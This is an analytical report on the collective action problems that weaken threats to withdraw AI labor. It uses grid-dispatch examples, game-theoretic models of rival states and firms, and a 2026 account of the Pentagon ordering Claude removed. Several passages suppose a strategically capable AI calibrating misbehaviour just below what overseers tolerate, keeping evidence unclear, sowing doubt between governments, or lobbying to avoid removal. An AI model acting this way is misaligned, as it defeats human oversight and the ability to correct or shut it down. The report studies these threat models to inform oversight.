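# Collective action problems in credibly threatening to withdraw AI labor

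## What it means to threaten to withdraw AI labor

A threat to withdraw AI labor is a threat to stop using AI for work that people have come to rely on. "AI labor" means work done by AI systems that people would otherwise have to do themselves or leave undone. Those who make such a threat hope to keep some power over the AI, the company that built it, or the organisation that runs it. Whether they can depends largely on overcoming a collective action problem, in which a group would gain if its members acted together, but each member has reasons to hold back.

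On an electricity grid, for example, the operator decides minute by minute which power stations run and at what output, so that supply matches demand. Engineers call this dispatch. Suppose the operator has handed dispatch to an AI system, and the government announces that it will order the AI's removal if it misbehaves, say by cutting power to a district for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Power supply is a critical function, meaning an activity whose interruption quickly causes serious harm. The government therefore has strong reasons both to want control over the AI and to hesitate before removing it.

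The case is hypothetical, but parts of it already exist. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict swings in supply and demand. As a result, the grid works second by second, faster than human operators can respond. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding more AI tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). These tools still leave a person in the control room, so AI-run dispatch remains some distance off. In September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report twice a year on their AI use, which so far includes facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities'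 use of AI* (2026).

### Who might respond to the threat

The most direct target of the threat is the AI system itself. Threatening it makes sense only if the system has aims that its removal would frustrate and can foresee that removal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system may need to keep operating to achieve some other objective, though whether this happens depends on the system and its constraints. The economist Thomas Schelling asked what makes small children and fanatics immune to threats. A simple demand-forecasting program is also immune, because it has nothing to lose and cannot understand the threat.

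The developer and the operator are easier to influence. A company that sells dispatch software loses revenue when customers leave, so it has a reason to find and repair faults. If the AI were withdrawn, a utility that runs the software would lose any savings it provides, so the utility has a reason to supervise the AI more closely. Because the threat acts on people and firms, it can work even if the AI has no aims.

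The threat becomes more important as AI becomes strategically capable, meaning that it can predict how people will respond to its actions and choose them accordingly. Testing may miss behaviour that appears only in real use, and AI systems can make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to inspect. Threatening withdrawal is less demanding, because overseers need only recognise misbehaviour and respond to it, not understand how the system reaches its decisions. Even this is difficult. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

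A second condition is that the AI and its developer must benefit from good behaviour. If the government intends to remove the AI next year whatever happens, neither gains anything by behaving well until then. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, uses a small game to show that some threats fail unless they come with a promise of better treatment if the threatened party complies. A threat to withdraw AI labor therefore carries an implied promise to leave well-behaved AI in place.

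The foresight that lets a system respond to a threat also lets it work out whether the threat is a bluff.

### Withdrawal, supplier substitution and development pauses

People use phrases like "switching off AI" for measures that stop different things. Withdrawal means ending the use of AI labor in a function, so that people or simpler tools do the work or the work stops. In the grid case, human dispatchers would return to the control room with conventional software. Supplier substitution means replacing one AI system with another. The grid operator would switch to a competing AI company, and an AI would still run dispatch. A development pause means stopping the training of new AI systems while those already in use keep working, so the current model would continue to dispatch power.

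Supplier substitution can hurt a developer badly while doing little harm to the public, so the threat is comparatively easy to believe. But it leaves dependence on AI labor unchanged, so a customer's ability to switch suppliers doesn't show that it could do without AI. Substitution also offers no protection if the competing systems share the same fault.

A development pause has different obstacles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter one another's dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, whether it began at once or when tests detected hazardous capabilities such as hacking. Militaries want those capabilities, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Both objections concern the building of future systems, so whether a pause would hold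 is a separate question from whether people could do without AI that is already installed, for example in a control room.

### Working backwards from the moment of decision

A threat is credible if whoever made it would still choose to carry it out when the time came. Once the AI has misbehaved, the government must decide whether to withdraw the AI's labor. It can't change its earlier threat or undo the harm already done, so it will compare the further harm that withdrawal would prevent with what it would lose by withdrawing at that point. If the harm prevented is greater, it will withdraw. An AI or developer that can predict this comparison before deciding whether to misbehave knows whether to take the threat seriously.

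In the simplest case, a single decision-maker controls all AI use, with no competitors to watch and nobody to persuade. Suppose that leaving a misbehaving AI in place carries an expected loss of 28 units (for example, a 28 per cent chance of losing 100), and that withdrawal prevents all of it. If withdrawal itself causes a loss of 10 units, the decision-maker is 18 units better off withdrawing, so the threat is credible. If dependence on the AI then grows until withdrawal would cause a loss of 40 units, withdrawing would leave the decision-maker 12 units worse off. The threat is then no longer credible, even though the AI is just as dangerous and the decision-maker has the same legal powers and the same off switch.

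Dependence weakens the threat without eliminating it. At a cost of 40, the decision-maker would still act against a danger worth 50. But dependence raises the amount of danger it will tolerate, and a strategically capable system that knew this limit could keep its conduct just below it.

Schelling uses the word "threat" slightly more narrowly than this report does. For him, someone makes a threat only if they would plainly prefer not to carry it out when the occasion arose. If they would want to carry it out anyway, he suggests calling the announcement a "warning". At a cost of 10, then, the decision-maker is only warning the AI. At 40 it is making a threat in Schelling's sense, and it needs some form of commitment, meaning an arrangement that changes its own later incentives. According to Schelling, a penalty for backing down makes a threat believable only if it is large enough to reverse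 the choice, so in this example the decision-maker would have to face a penalty of more than 12 for leaving the AI in place.

He also rejects the common idea that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the side making it. Removing AI from dispatch might well hurt the public more than the developer, but this matters only if it affects whether the government would go through with the removal. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter from another of Schelling's books, makes a related distinction between threats that are persuasive by themselves and threats that someone has to make persuasive. A country's threat to defend its own territory is persuasive by itself, but its promise to fight for a distant ally takes constant effort to keep believable. As dependence on AI grows, the threat to withdraw it stops being persuasive by itself and has to be made persuasive.

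One objection is that this arithmetic covers only a single occasion. A decision-maker that withdraws the AI at a loss of 12 shows every other developer that it will carry out its threats, and the resulting good behaviour may be worth more than 12. Schelling reasons this way about trust, which can survive because each party values future agreements more than what it could gain by cheating once. The objection is persuasive where misbehaviour is frequent and mild. It is weaker if dependence keeps growing, since each later withdrawal then causes a larger loss than the last, and it fails if the first serious incident is so bad that there is no later occasion to benefit from.

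### Why a sensible plan comes apart

A plan to use AI widely and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous sounds prudent when adopted. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent if it is best at the outset but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the idea its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later choices will follow the same principle. They show that a government that always chooses consistently in this sense can end up with a worse outcome than one bound by a rule, even if it is well informed and everyone agrees on the goal.

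Their example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there. But once the houses are built, the best remaining option is to pay for dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government then protects them. If they had known that the government wouldn't build dams, they would have stayed away.

In the two-period version of the argument, let *x*₁ be what people do in the first period and *π*₂ the government's policy in the second. Let *S* be the social goal, and let *X*₁ and *X*₂ describe how people's actions respond to policy and to what came before. A government that waits until the second period takes *x*₁ as given, and so leaves out the term

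(∂*X*₁/∂*π*₂) · [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁)].

The first factor is how much the expected later policy changes earlier behaviour. The bracketed term is how much that earlier behaviour affects the social goal, both directly and through what people do afterwards. Waiting does damage unless one of the two is zero.

Neither is likely to be zero for the grid. Here *x*₁ is the extent to which utilities and their customers organize around AI, and *π*₂ is the decision whether to withdraw it. Even a government with sole control over AI use does not decide how many trained dispatchers each utility keeps. If utilities expect the government to withdraw misbehaving AI, they keep their dispatchers, withdrawal costs 10, and the government withdraws it. If they expect the government to relent, they let the dispatchers go, the cost reaches 40, and the government relents. Either expectation proves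 correct, even though the AI and the 28 units of danger are the same in both cases.

A government's past conduct affects which expectation people form. *Rules vs. Discretion*, the St. Louis Fed's account of the same theory for general readers, makes this point with flood relief. After a flood, helping the victims is desirable, and people who have seen earlier bailouts will be less likely to believe an announcement that there will be no more. Similarly, if a government lets AI stay after a first incident and then a second, utilities will be less likely to believe its next threat to withdraw it.

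### How dependence raises the cost

The example didn't explain why the cost of withdrawal rose from 10 to 40. On the grid, the cost might be 10 in the early years, when dispatchers still work alongside the AI and could take over, though they would make decisions more slowly and waste fuel. Later the dispatchers retire and nobody trains new ones. Engineers add equipment that needs adjusting every second, which no human team could manage. Factories and hospitals plan on a steadier supply than people alone could provide. Each change is reasonable at the time, but it raises the cost of withdrawal.

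Hendrycks and colleagues forecast the same drift across a whole economy. AI would start with emails and administrative tasks, then take on complex projects, and eventually manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. Firms that refused to rely on it would lose ground to those that did. Once AI set the pace of business, keeping up would require still more AI, and people would lose the skills they needed to take charge again. They expect shutting AI off to become increasingly harmful, until it resembles shutting off today's power grids. They offer no measurements of how fast that harm would grow, but the mechanism is plausible because it requires no bad intent. Developers competing for customers have every reason to make their products hard to do without, and an AI can become indispensable by being useful, even if it has no plans of its own.

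People grow attached to AI systems they treat as companions, and some will come to worry about the systems' welfare. Either feeling would also make it harder to withdraw AI labor, even where the work was easy to replace.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an organisation can keep the legal right to stop a system, and physical access to it, yet find both increasingly hard to use because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, since fallback capacity (people and simpler systems kept ready to take over) can limit the disruption from stopping the system. They also note that switching off one component may leave a wider process running. An order to remove the dispatch AI would not cover other automated systems that had already acted on its output, and a full withdrawal would have to deal with those too.

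Partial withdrawal, with some operators using AI and others not, may cause its own problems. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that the whole grid's performance began to decline as more operators acquired AI. Operators without AI struggled to interpret the unexpected actions of those with it. An operator that returned to human dispatch while its neighbours kept their AI would presumably have the same difficulty.

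The cost today is hard to estimate. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in utilities' increasing use of AI. The known uses there, such as inspections and customer service, look closer to the 10 than to the 40, but the public record is thin. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said in October 2026 that his office knew the state's utilities were using AI, but that the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). A government that does not know where AI is used cannot estimate the cost of removing it, and will find it hard to convince anyone that it has.

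### From one decision-maker to many

The single decision-maker is a simplification, and no country has anything close to one. A government may regulate its own grid, but it does not control the grids, companies and armies of other states. Its officials answer to voters, and private firms own much of the AI it would have to remove.

In an example from Schelling, one man with a gun and six bullets holds up twenty others. The twenty can overpower him if they are willing to lose six of their number. But if they cannot agree on how to share the risk, there may be nobody willing to go first, and then they cannot make a convincing threat. A threat to withdraw AI labor can fail in the same way, because withdrawal may be worthwhile for the group as a whole but not for whoever has to act.

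Rivals, voters and lobbyists can each undermine a threat to withdraw AI labor. A country or company that gives up AI labor alone may lose ground to rivals that keep it. Governments already think in these terms. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, counts the adoption of AI across the economy and its use for military power among five races in which nations compete. Voters may resist withdrawal because it would immediately bring higher bills or worse services, while the harm it is meant to avert may never come. Firms that sell the AI and customers who have built their business on it are likely to lobby to keep it, perhaps with help from the AI systems themselves.

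## How rivals gain when one actor withdraws

Suppose two countries share a power grid, and each has handed dispatch to an AI system. A serious failure on either side could black out both countries. Neither government can remove the other's AI, so each has to think about its neighbour as well as the AI.

If only one country withdraws, a neighboring country's AI can still cause the blackout. The country that withdrew also has to compete with one that didn't. Its electricity becomes more expensive and less reliable, and some of its factories move across the border. Its competitive loss is what it loses to its rival in this way, beyond the output it gives up by doing without AI. Lone withdrawal means that one actor withdraws while its rivals keep using AI. Joint withdrawal means that enough actors withdraw at once to remove the danger and to stop any rival from profiting.

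### A game with two actors

In an invented example, a blackout would do 100 units of harm to each country. If both keep their AI, the chance of a blackout is 30 per cent, so each expects to lose 30 units. If both withdraw, a 2 per cent chance remains because human dispatchers also make mistakes. Each then expects to lose 2 units from a blackout and 10 from the withdrawal itself, a total of 12. Joint withdrawal therefore leaves each country 18 units better off, the same gain the single decision-maker made when withdrawal meant losing 10 units.

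Now suppose that lone withdrawal cuts the chance of a blackout only to 25 per cent. The country that withdrew has an expected loss of 25 units from the blackout, 10 from the withdrawal and 8 from competitive loss, or 43 in all. Its neighbour also expects to lose 25 from the blackout but gains 5 from business that crosses the border, so its expected loss is only 20. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation, assuming that lone withdrawal cuts the chance to 15 per cent.

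| Outcome for a country | Lone withdrawal cuts the chance to 25% | Lone withdrawal cuts the chance to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep AI | −30 | −30 |
| Both withdraw | −12 | −12 |
| It withdraws alone | −43 | −33 |
| It keeps AI alone | −20 | −10 |

At 25 per cent, a government that expects its neighbour to withdraw should withdraw too, because −12 is better than −20. If it expects its neighbour to keep AI, it should keep its own, because −30 is better than −43. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both countries would be better off withdrawing together, but if both currently use AI, neither gains by withdrawing alone.

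A government gains 8 units by withdrawing if its neighbour also withdraws, and loses 13 if the neighbour doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the neighbour withdraws, withdrawing has a positive expected gain when 8*p* is greater than 13(1 − *p*), or when *p* exceeds 13/21, about 62 per cent. A government that has no idea what its neighbour will do, and puts the chance at 50 per cent, should keep its AI.

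Doubt in one government can also create doubt in the other. If one government suspects that the other is only 55 per cent confident, it should expect the other to keep its AI, and so it keeps its own. An AI or a developer could therefore defeat the threat by making each government unsure of the other, without convincing either that the AI was safe.

At 15 per cent, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expects its neighbour to withdraw now does better by keeping AI (−10 against −12), as does one that expects its neighbour to keep AI (−30 against −33). Yet both governments prefer joint withdrawal to both keeping AI.

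Cooperation becomes harder when lone withdrawal achieves more, because the second country then has less to add. If lone withdrawal leaves the danger at 25 per cent, the second country to withdraw removes another 23 units of expected harm and loses 15, 10 from the withdrawal itself and 5 from lost business. If it leaves the danger at 15 per cent, the second country still loses 15 but removes only 13. With these losses, the game is an assurance game if lone withdrawal leaves the danger above 17 per cent and a prisoner's dilemma between 12 and 17. Below 12 per cent, each country would withdraw if it were sure that the other would not, but would prefer that the other withdraw alone.

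### Reassurance or penalties

In the assurance game, the governments lack confidence in each other. One of them can build it by withdrawing first and openly, because its neighbour then does best by withdrawing too. Inspections and conditional promises can also build confidence, with less risk to whoever moves first.

None of this works in the prisoner's dilemma, because a government that is certain its neighbour will withdraw still does better by keeping AI (−10 instead of −12). Somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 2 units on a country that keeps AI while its neighbour withdraws would turn the dilemma into an assurance game. A penalty of more than 3 on any country that keeps AI would make withdrawal the better choice whatever its neighbour does. A tariff could also work if it cut the gain from being the only country to keep AI from 5 units to less than 3.

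A mistaken diagnosis is therefore harmful. If a government treats a prisoner's dilemma as a problem of trust, it may withdraw first to set an example and end up as the only one to do so, with a payoff of −33. If it threatens sanctions when its neighbour is merely nervous, it may confirm the neighbour's fears.

Growing dependence on AI can turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the 25 per cent case, if the loss from withdrawal rises from 10 to 15, the confidence each government needs that the other will withdraw rises from 62 to 86 per cent. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the loss exceeds 18, because neither government would then withdraw even if it were certain the other would. Above 28, joint withdrawal is worse than leaving the AI in place. A single decision-maker would withdraw at any loss below 28, so having a rival lowers the limit by 10 units.

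All of this assumes the danger is shared. If each country's AI could black out only that country, withdrawal would cut a country's own danger from 30 to 2 whatever its neighbour did. A country that withdrew alone would lose 2 + 10 + 8 = 20 rather than 30, so it would withdraw despite its competitive loss.

### When ten actors must all withdraw

Most grids, markets and alliances have more than two members. Suppose ten operators run AI on the same grid, and any one of the ten systems could bring it down. If each operator independently has a 90 per cent chance of withdrawing its system, the chance that all ten withdraw is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. So although each operator is likely to withdraw, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one system remains and could still bring down the grid.

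The party under threat can make the same calculation. Suppose it would gain 40 by misbehaving and lose 100 if all ten operators withdrew, but could carry on much as before if even one stayed. Against a single operator that was 90 per cent likely to withdraw, its expected loss would be 90, so it would behave. Against ten such operators deciding independently, its expected loss would be about 35, which is less than it would gain by misbehaving. Dividing the threat among many operators weakens it most against an AI system that could pursue its aims from any one operator's control room, and less against a developer, which loses revenue with each customer that leaves.

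The operators can also calculate that, if each is 90 per cent reliable, the chance that the other nine will all withdraw is only 39 per cent. If they need the same 62 per cent confidence as the two governments, none of them should withdraw, so the 90 per cent estimate was too optimistic. Each would have to be about 95 per cent reliable before the others had reason to withdraw too.

Requiring all ten to withdraw greatly reduces the chance of success. If nine withdrawals were enough to make the grid safe, the chance would be 74 per cent, and if eight were enough, 93 per cent.

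The 35 per cent figure also assumes that the ten operators decide independently, which they rarely do. At one extreme, they all follow the same signal, such as a regulator's order that they all obey on the same 90 per cent of occasions, so joint withdrawal happens 90 per cent of the time. In a less extreme case, the evidence of misbehaviour is clear four times in five. Each operator has a 99 per cent chance of withdrawing when the evidence is clear and a 54 per cent chance when it is not. Each still withdraws 90 per cent of the time on average, but all ten withdraw together 72 per cent of the time.

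If ten operators decide independently and each withdraws 90 per cent of the time, all ten withdraw together about 35 per cent of the time. The chance is higher if they respond to the same evidence, but a strategically capable AI would try to keep that evidence unclear, and in unclear cases all ten withdraw together only about twice in a thousand. Links between the operators' decisions can also lower the chance. If the operators take turns holding out, with exactly one always staying because it sees the others leaving and wants their business, then each withdraws 90 per cent of the time but all ten never withdraw together.

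### Formal models of a race between states

Researchers have studied similar games about the race to build more powerful AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. If a state wins safely, it receives 1 and its rival receives 1 − *W*, where the winner's advantage *W* runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer a loss of *C*.

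The safety level *s* is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. The authors base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, while granting that such surveys are very uncertain. State *i*, facing rival *j*, expects

*P*(*i* wins) · [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + *P*(*i* loses) · [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*].

A state's chance of winning the race to superintelligence depends on the gap in capability between it and its rival, and on *σ*, the uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take. A state improves its odds by racing while its rival pauses. When *σ* is 0.1, this raises its chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 82%.

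The authors then ask how large *C* must be before a state prefers to pause. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Pausing pays if the rival also pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

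In the first row, both states race if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. This region, called Preemption, includes the prisoner's dilemma. If catastrophe is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause without needing to trust each other (Safe Harmony). Between these thresholds, in the region called Trust, the states are in an assurance game. At *C* = 2, a state would have to be 79 per cent sure that its rival would pause before pausing itself, and at *C* = 3 only 48 per cent sure.

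Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. If the leader would win an equal contest 88 per cent of the time, and *W* and *σ* are as in the first row, Subversion occurs when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, contrary to the common view that racing always is. They add that the scope for a moratorium looks limited at present but is probably growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that people take the danger more seriously. These are good evidence of concern, but a state's interest in a moratorium depends on how bad catastrophe looks compared with the value of winning, and governments could come to value winning more at the same time. The model's assumptions also favor pausing. Two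 equal states that both pause still each have an even chance of building superintelligence safely, so "pausing" here is closer to careful development than to stopping.

Tan (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in a second preprint, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan assumes that the race is already under way, so the rival will deploy its system unless the other state does so first. Let *V* be the value of the system, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the harm of a catastrophe, *I* the cost of deploying and *S* the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The first to deploy expects (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the other state expects *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. Because the catastrophe term is the same in both, a state should deploy first once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however large *D* is.

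For example, let *I* be 10, *π* one half, *S* zero and *D* 100. Each state will deploy as soon as the system is worth more than 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 120. Between those figures, which Tan calls the "suicide region", a state deploys at an expected loss because standing aside would be worse. If *D* rises to 1,000, the region widens to between 20 and 1,020. Tan also shows that a state which believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first. This reason grows with *D*, so on this account the people most afraid of catastrophe may race hardest.

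Fear of a shared danger encourages an actor to withdraw alone only if doing so reduces the danger, and the two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about whether it does. In Tan's model it doesn't, since the rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and its win would be safe, so a large enough *C* justifies pausing alone. The two-country game falls between these models. A country that withdraws alone loses 18 units but cuts the chance of a blackout from 30 to 25 per cent, so withdrawing is worthwhile if a blackout would do more than 360 units of harm. If withdrawing left the chance at 30 per cent, it would never be worthwhile, however great the harm.

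Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a much simpler account of rivalry. They suppose that a country's security is

*U*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − *ψm*ⱼ,

where *m*ᵢ is the capability of its own AI, *m*ⱼ that of its rival's, and *ψ*, the rivalry coefficient, is how much the rival's capability hurts. They also assume that making AI safer slows its progress. A country that pauses alone to improve safety therefore becomes less secure, and each country cuts safety to the lowest level it can get away with. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma and apply the same reasoning to competing AI laboratories.

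They present this as a sketch, and the formula alone can't support the whole argument. It has no term for the harm AI might do, so pausing alone is a mistake by assumption. It also doesn't guarantee a dilemma. If *ψ* is less than 1, two countries that both slow down end up less secure than if both had raced, so they have nothing to gain from cooperating. They gain only if *ψ* is greater than 1 or if the harm from unsafe AI is added back in, as Catalini and colleagues do when they compare the outcome with what would be best for the world. The formula does show how rivalry looks to a government that worries about its position today and leaves the danger from AI for someone to deal with later.

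### From races to AI already in use

These models describe development races, and only some of their logic applies equally well to AI labor. Whether a government should remove AI from its grid still depends on what its rivals will do. It also still matters whether governments would all withdraw if they trusted each other to do so, or would be tempted to keep using AI even then.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that there is no such thing as a GDP race, and that losing the AI race matters much less if the winner gains no decisive strategic advantage. Using AI to run power stations or process payments is like GDP in that there is no finish line. A country that stops falls further behind its rivals each day, but if it returns to AI after a month it can win back some of what it lost. A brief lone withdrawal may therefore be tolerable even if a permanent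 one would not be. Defence is an exception, because a rival might need only a few hours in which air defences were working badly.

Pausing also does little immediate harm in these models. A state that pauses gives up some of its chance of winning, but no hospital or control room stops working. Withdrawal causes direct losses, which the model of Roussel and colleagues leaves out. If pausing also caused each state a direct loss equal to a fifth of the value of a safe win, the lower threshold in the first row would rise from 1.6 to 3.2. Their result is therefore more encouraging for a development pause than for withdrawal from a critical function.

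By contrast, the more local the danger, the closer a country is to the case where it withdraws regardless of its rivals. In the race, catastrophe comes from whichever system wins. But AI already in use can fail wherever it runs, and a country's own AI may well be the greatest danger to its grid.

### Does competition displace those who resist?

The games above assume that someone weighs the options and chooses, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that needs no such choice. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. Leaders at every level will come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who give in will eventually displace those who resist.

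Hendrycks and colleagues also expect firms that refuse AI to lose ground, and Kulveit and colleagues add several reasons why they would. Training an expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people and nothing comparable for software. Once firms expect AI to take over a job, they stop training people to do it, which makes the takeover more likely. States that compete in defence or economic planning are under similar pressure.

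Firms that refuse to use AI could be displaced even if no firm changes its mind. Suppose two groups of firms start out equal in size, one using AI and the other refusing it, and the AI users grow 5 per cent faster each year. After 20 years the refusers have 27 per cent of the market, and after 50 years 8 per cent. This matters for the threat of withdrawal because the firms most willing to do without AI are the ones that shrink, leaving the decision to those least willing.

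The argument supports the claim that refusers lose market share better than it supports any claim about how fast they lose it. If their rivals' growth advantage is 1 per cent instead of 5, the refusers still have 45 per cent of the market after 20 years. Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and do not measure the size of the advantage. They are also mainly concerned with actors who refuse AI permanently. A utility that uses AI until the AI misbehaves keeps up with its competitors until then, except to the extent that paying for dispatchers and equipment it may never need sets it back.

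### Davidson's objection

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that competition is so hard to resist. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his response to the paper, he notes that a few states and companies lead in AI, mainly the United States and China and their companies. He sees no reason why the few dozen people in charge would compete so fiercely that they lost control of their own future. Governments can regulate companies, and cooperation is easier to sustain because few parties need to agree and they will deal with each other repeatedly.

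The two-country game supports his point about repetition, even as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the countries face the same choice every year, and each will go back to AI for good if the other cheats. A country that cheats gains 2 units in the first year and loses 18 in every later year. It should cooperate as long as it values next year's payoff at more than a tenth of this year's, and most governments are more patient than that. But each country has to be able to detect cheating and respond to it, and both have to survive long enough to do so. They will survive a blackout, but neither could retaliate after a catastrophe that nobody recovers from.

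Davidson also mostly assumes that AI does what people want and gives leaders honest advice, including about where competition is taking them. He says he finds the competitive pressures much more worrying if this isn't so. But a threat to withdraw AI labor is meant for cases where an AI has misbehaved, and in those cases leaders can't count on its advice about whether to remove it.

Davidson then tries to make the best case against his own view. He imagines some 20 leading AI companies, several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of executives and officials with a say. They distrust one another, and none can confirm that another's AI will keep a bargain. If all 20 companies had to withdraw and each had a 90 per cent chance of doing so, they would succeed 12 per cent of the time. Davidson finds this case more convincing than he expected, but he still thinks power will be concentrated in fewer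 hands.

Replying to him in the comments, one co-author of the original paper rejected the idea that a few dozen people steer a state or a large corporation, since the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they direct it. Another observed that there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. This difficulty doesn't appear in the two-country game because its countries are identical. If withdrawal costs one country 10 units and the other 25, the second will not follow the first unless it receives more than 7 in compensation, and the first would pay up to 18. Any amount in between would leave both better off than keeping their AI, but the grid may fail before they agree on one.

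Davidson's objection weakens the strongest version of the displacement claim, that competitive pressure determines what everyone does, regardless of what they want. A handful of leaders with years to negotiate could probably avoid this outcome. But the objection is less reassuring for a government that must decide this week whether to switch off a misbehaving system while its rivals wait to see what happens.

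### Firms under one government, states under none

Much of the disagreement comes from treating firms and states alike. Rival firms, unlike rival states, usually have a government above them. If it orders every electricity company in the country to withdraw at once, no domestic rival can profit by holding out. In the two-actor game, an order that everyone obeys means that either both firms withdraw or neither does. Withdrawing together is better (−12 against −30), even if the firms faced a prisoner's dilemma before the order.

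Liability law can have some of the same effect in advance. Catalini and colleagues consider firms that decide how much to spend on checking their AI's output. The less a firm has to pay for the damage its AI does, the less it spends on checking, down to the bare minimum if it pays almost nothing. A government that raises liability for every firm gives each a reason to be careful without putting careful firms at a disadvantage to domestic rivals.

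Foreign competition limits what a single government can do, more in some industries than in others. Households can't buy electricity from a company on another continent, so utilities would lose few customers if their government ordered them to remove AI from dispatch, though factories with high power bills might move abroad. A software company or a bank under a similar order could lose business to foreign competitors within weeks. In those industries, a government that restrains its own companies strengthens another country's, so competition between firms becomes competition between states. Kulveit and colleagues give this as one reason not to expect states to hold companies back, along with companies' influence over the state.

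Nobody can issue the order to rival states. Tan suggests closing the suicide region either by making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm or by sharing the prize. Sharing would work well in theory. In the earlier example, if the state that came second received 40 per cent of the value, each state would wait until the system was worth 100, instead of 20, before deploying first. But somebody has to collect the damages, and the winner has to hand over the money after it has won. Courts can enforce both when the rivals are companies in one country, whereas states would have to bind themselves.

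A state is not really a single player either, which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of their model. In the United States, for instance, the governing party faces a presidential election every four years, which can favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interests. A government might therefore keep its AI even when it believes its rivals' offers to withdraw.

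## What happened when AI was ordered out or companies stopped

In 2026 the US government ordered one AI model out of its armed forces and drove another off the market for two and a half weeks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, twice paused the training of its most capable models. Hardly anyone involved in these events had to do without AI labor.

### The order to remove Claude

The largest case concerns Claude, Anthropic's language model. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. In early 2026 it was still the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The Pentagon used it mainly to sort through intelligence reports, summarise them and find patterns faster than an analyst could, according to a source in CBS News'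 *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Many analysts used Claude through Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence data, which the software company Palantir runs.

A retired admiral told CBS News that in the war with Iran, the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and AI was doing work that used to take days. Claude could not fire a weapon. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described it to Scientific American as something like a chatbot on top of existing software.

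Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, decided that every AI contract must allow "any lawful use", and at a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and stop his department and its partners from working with it. He also said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Hegseth's threat to compel supply, made alongside the threat of a ban, suggests that the department badly needed Claude.

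Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies that had built it into their work, such as the Pentagon, six months to stop. About an hour later Hegseth repeated the six-month limit and barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

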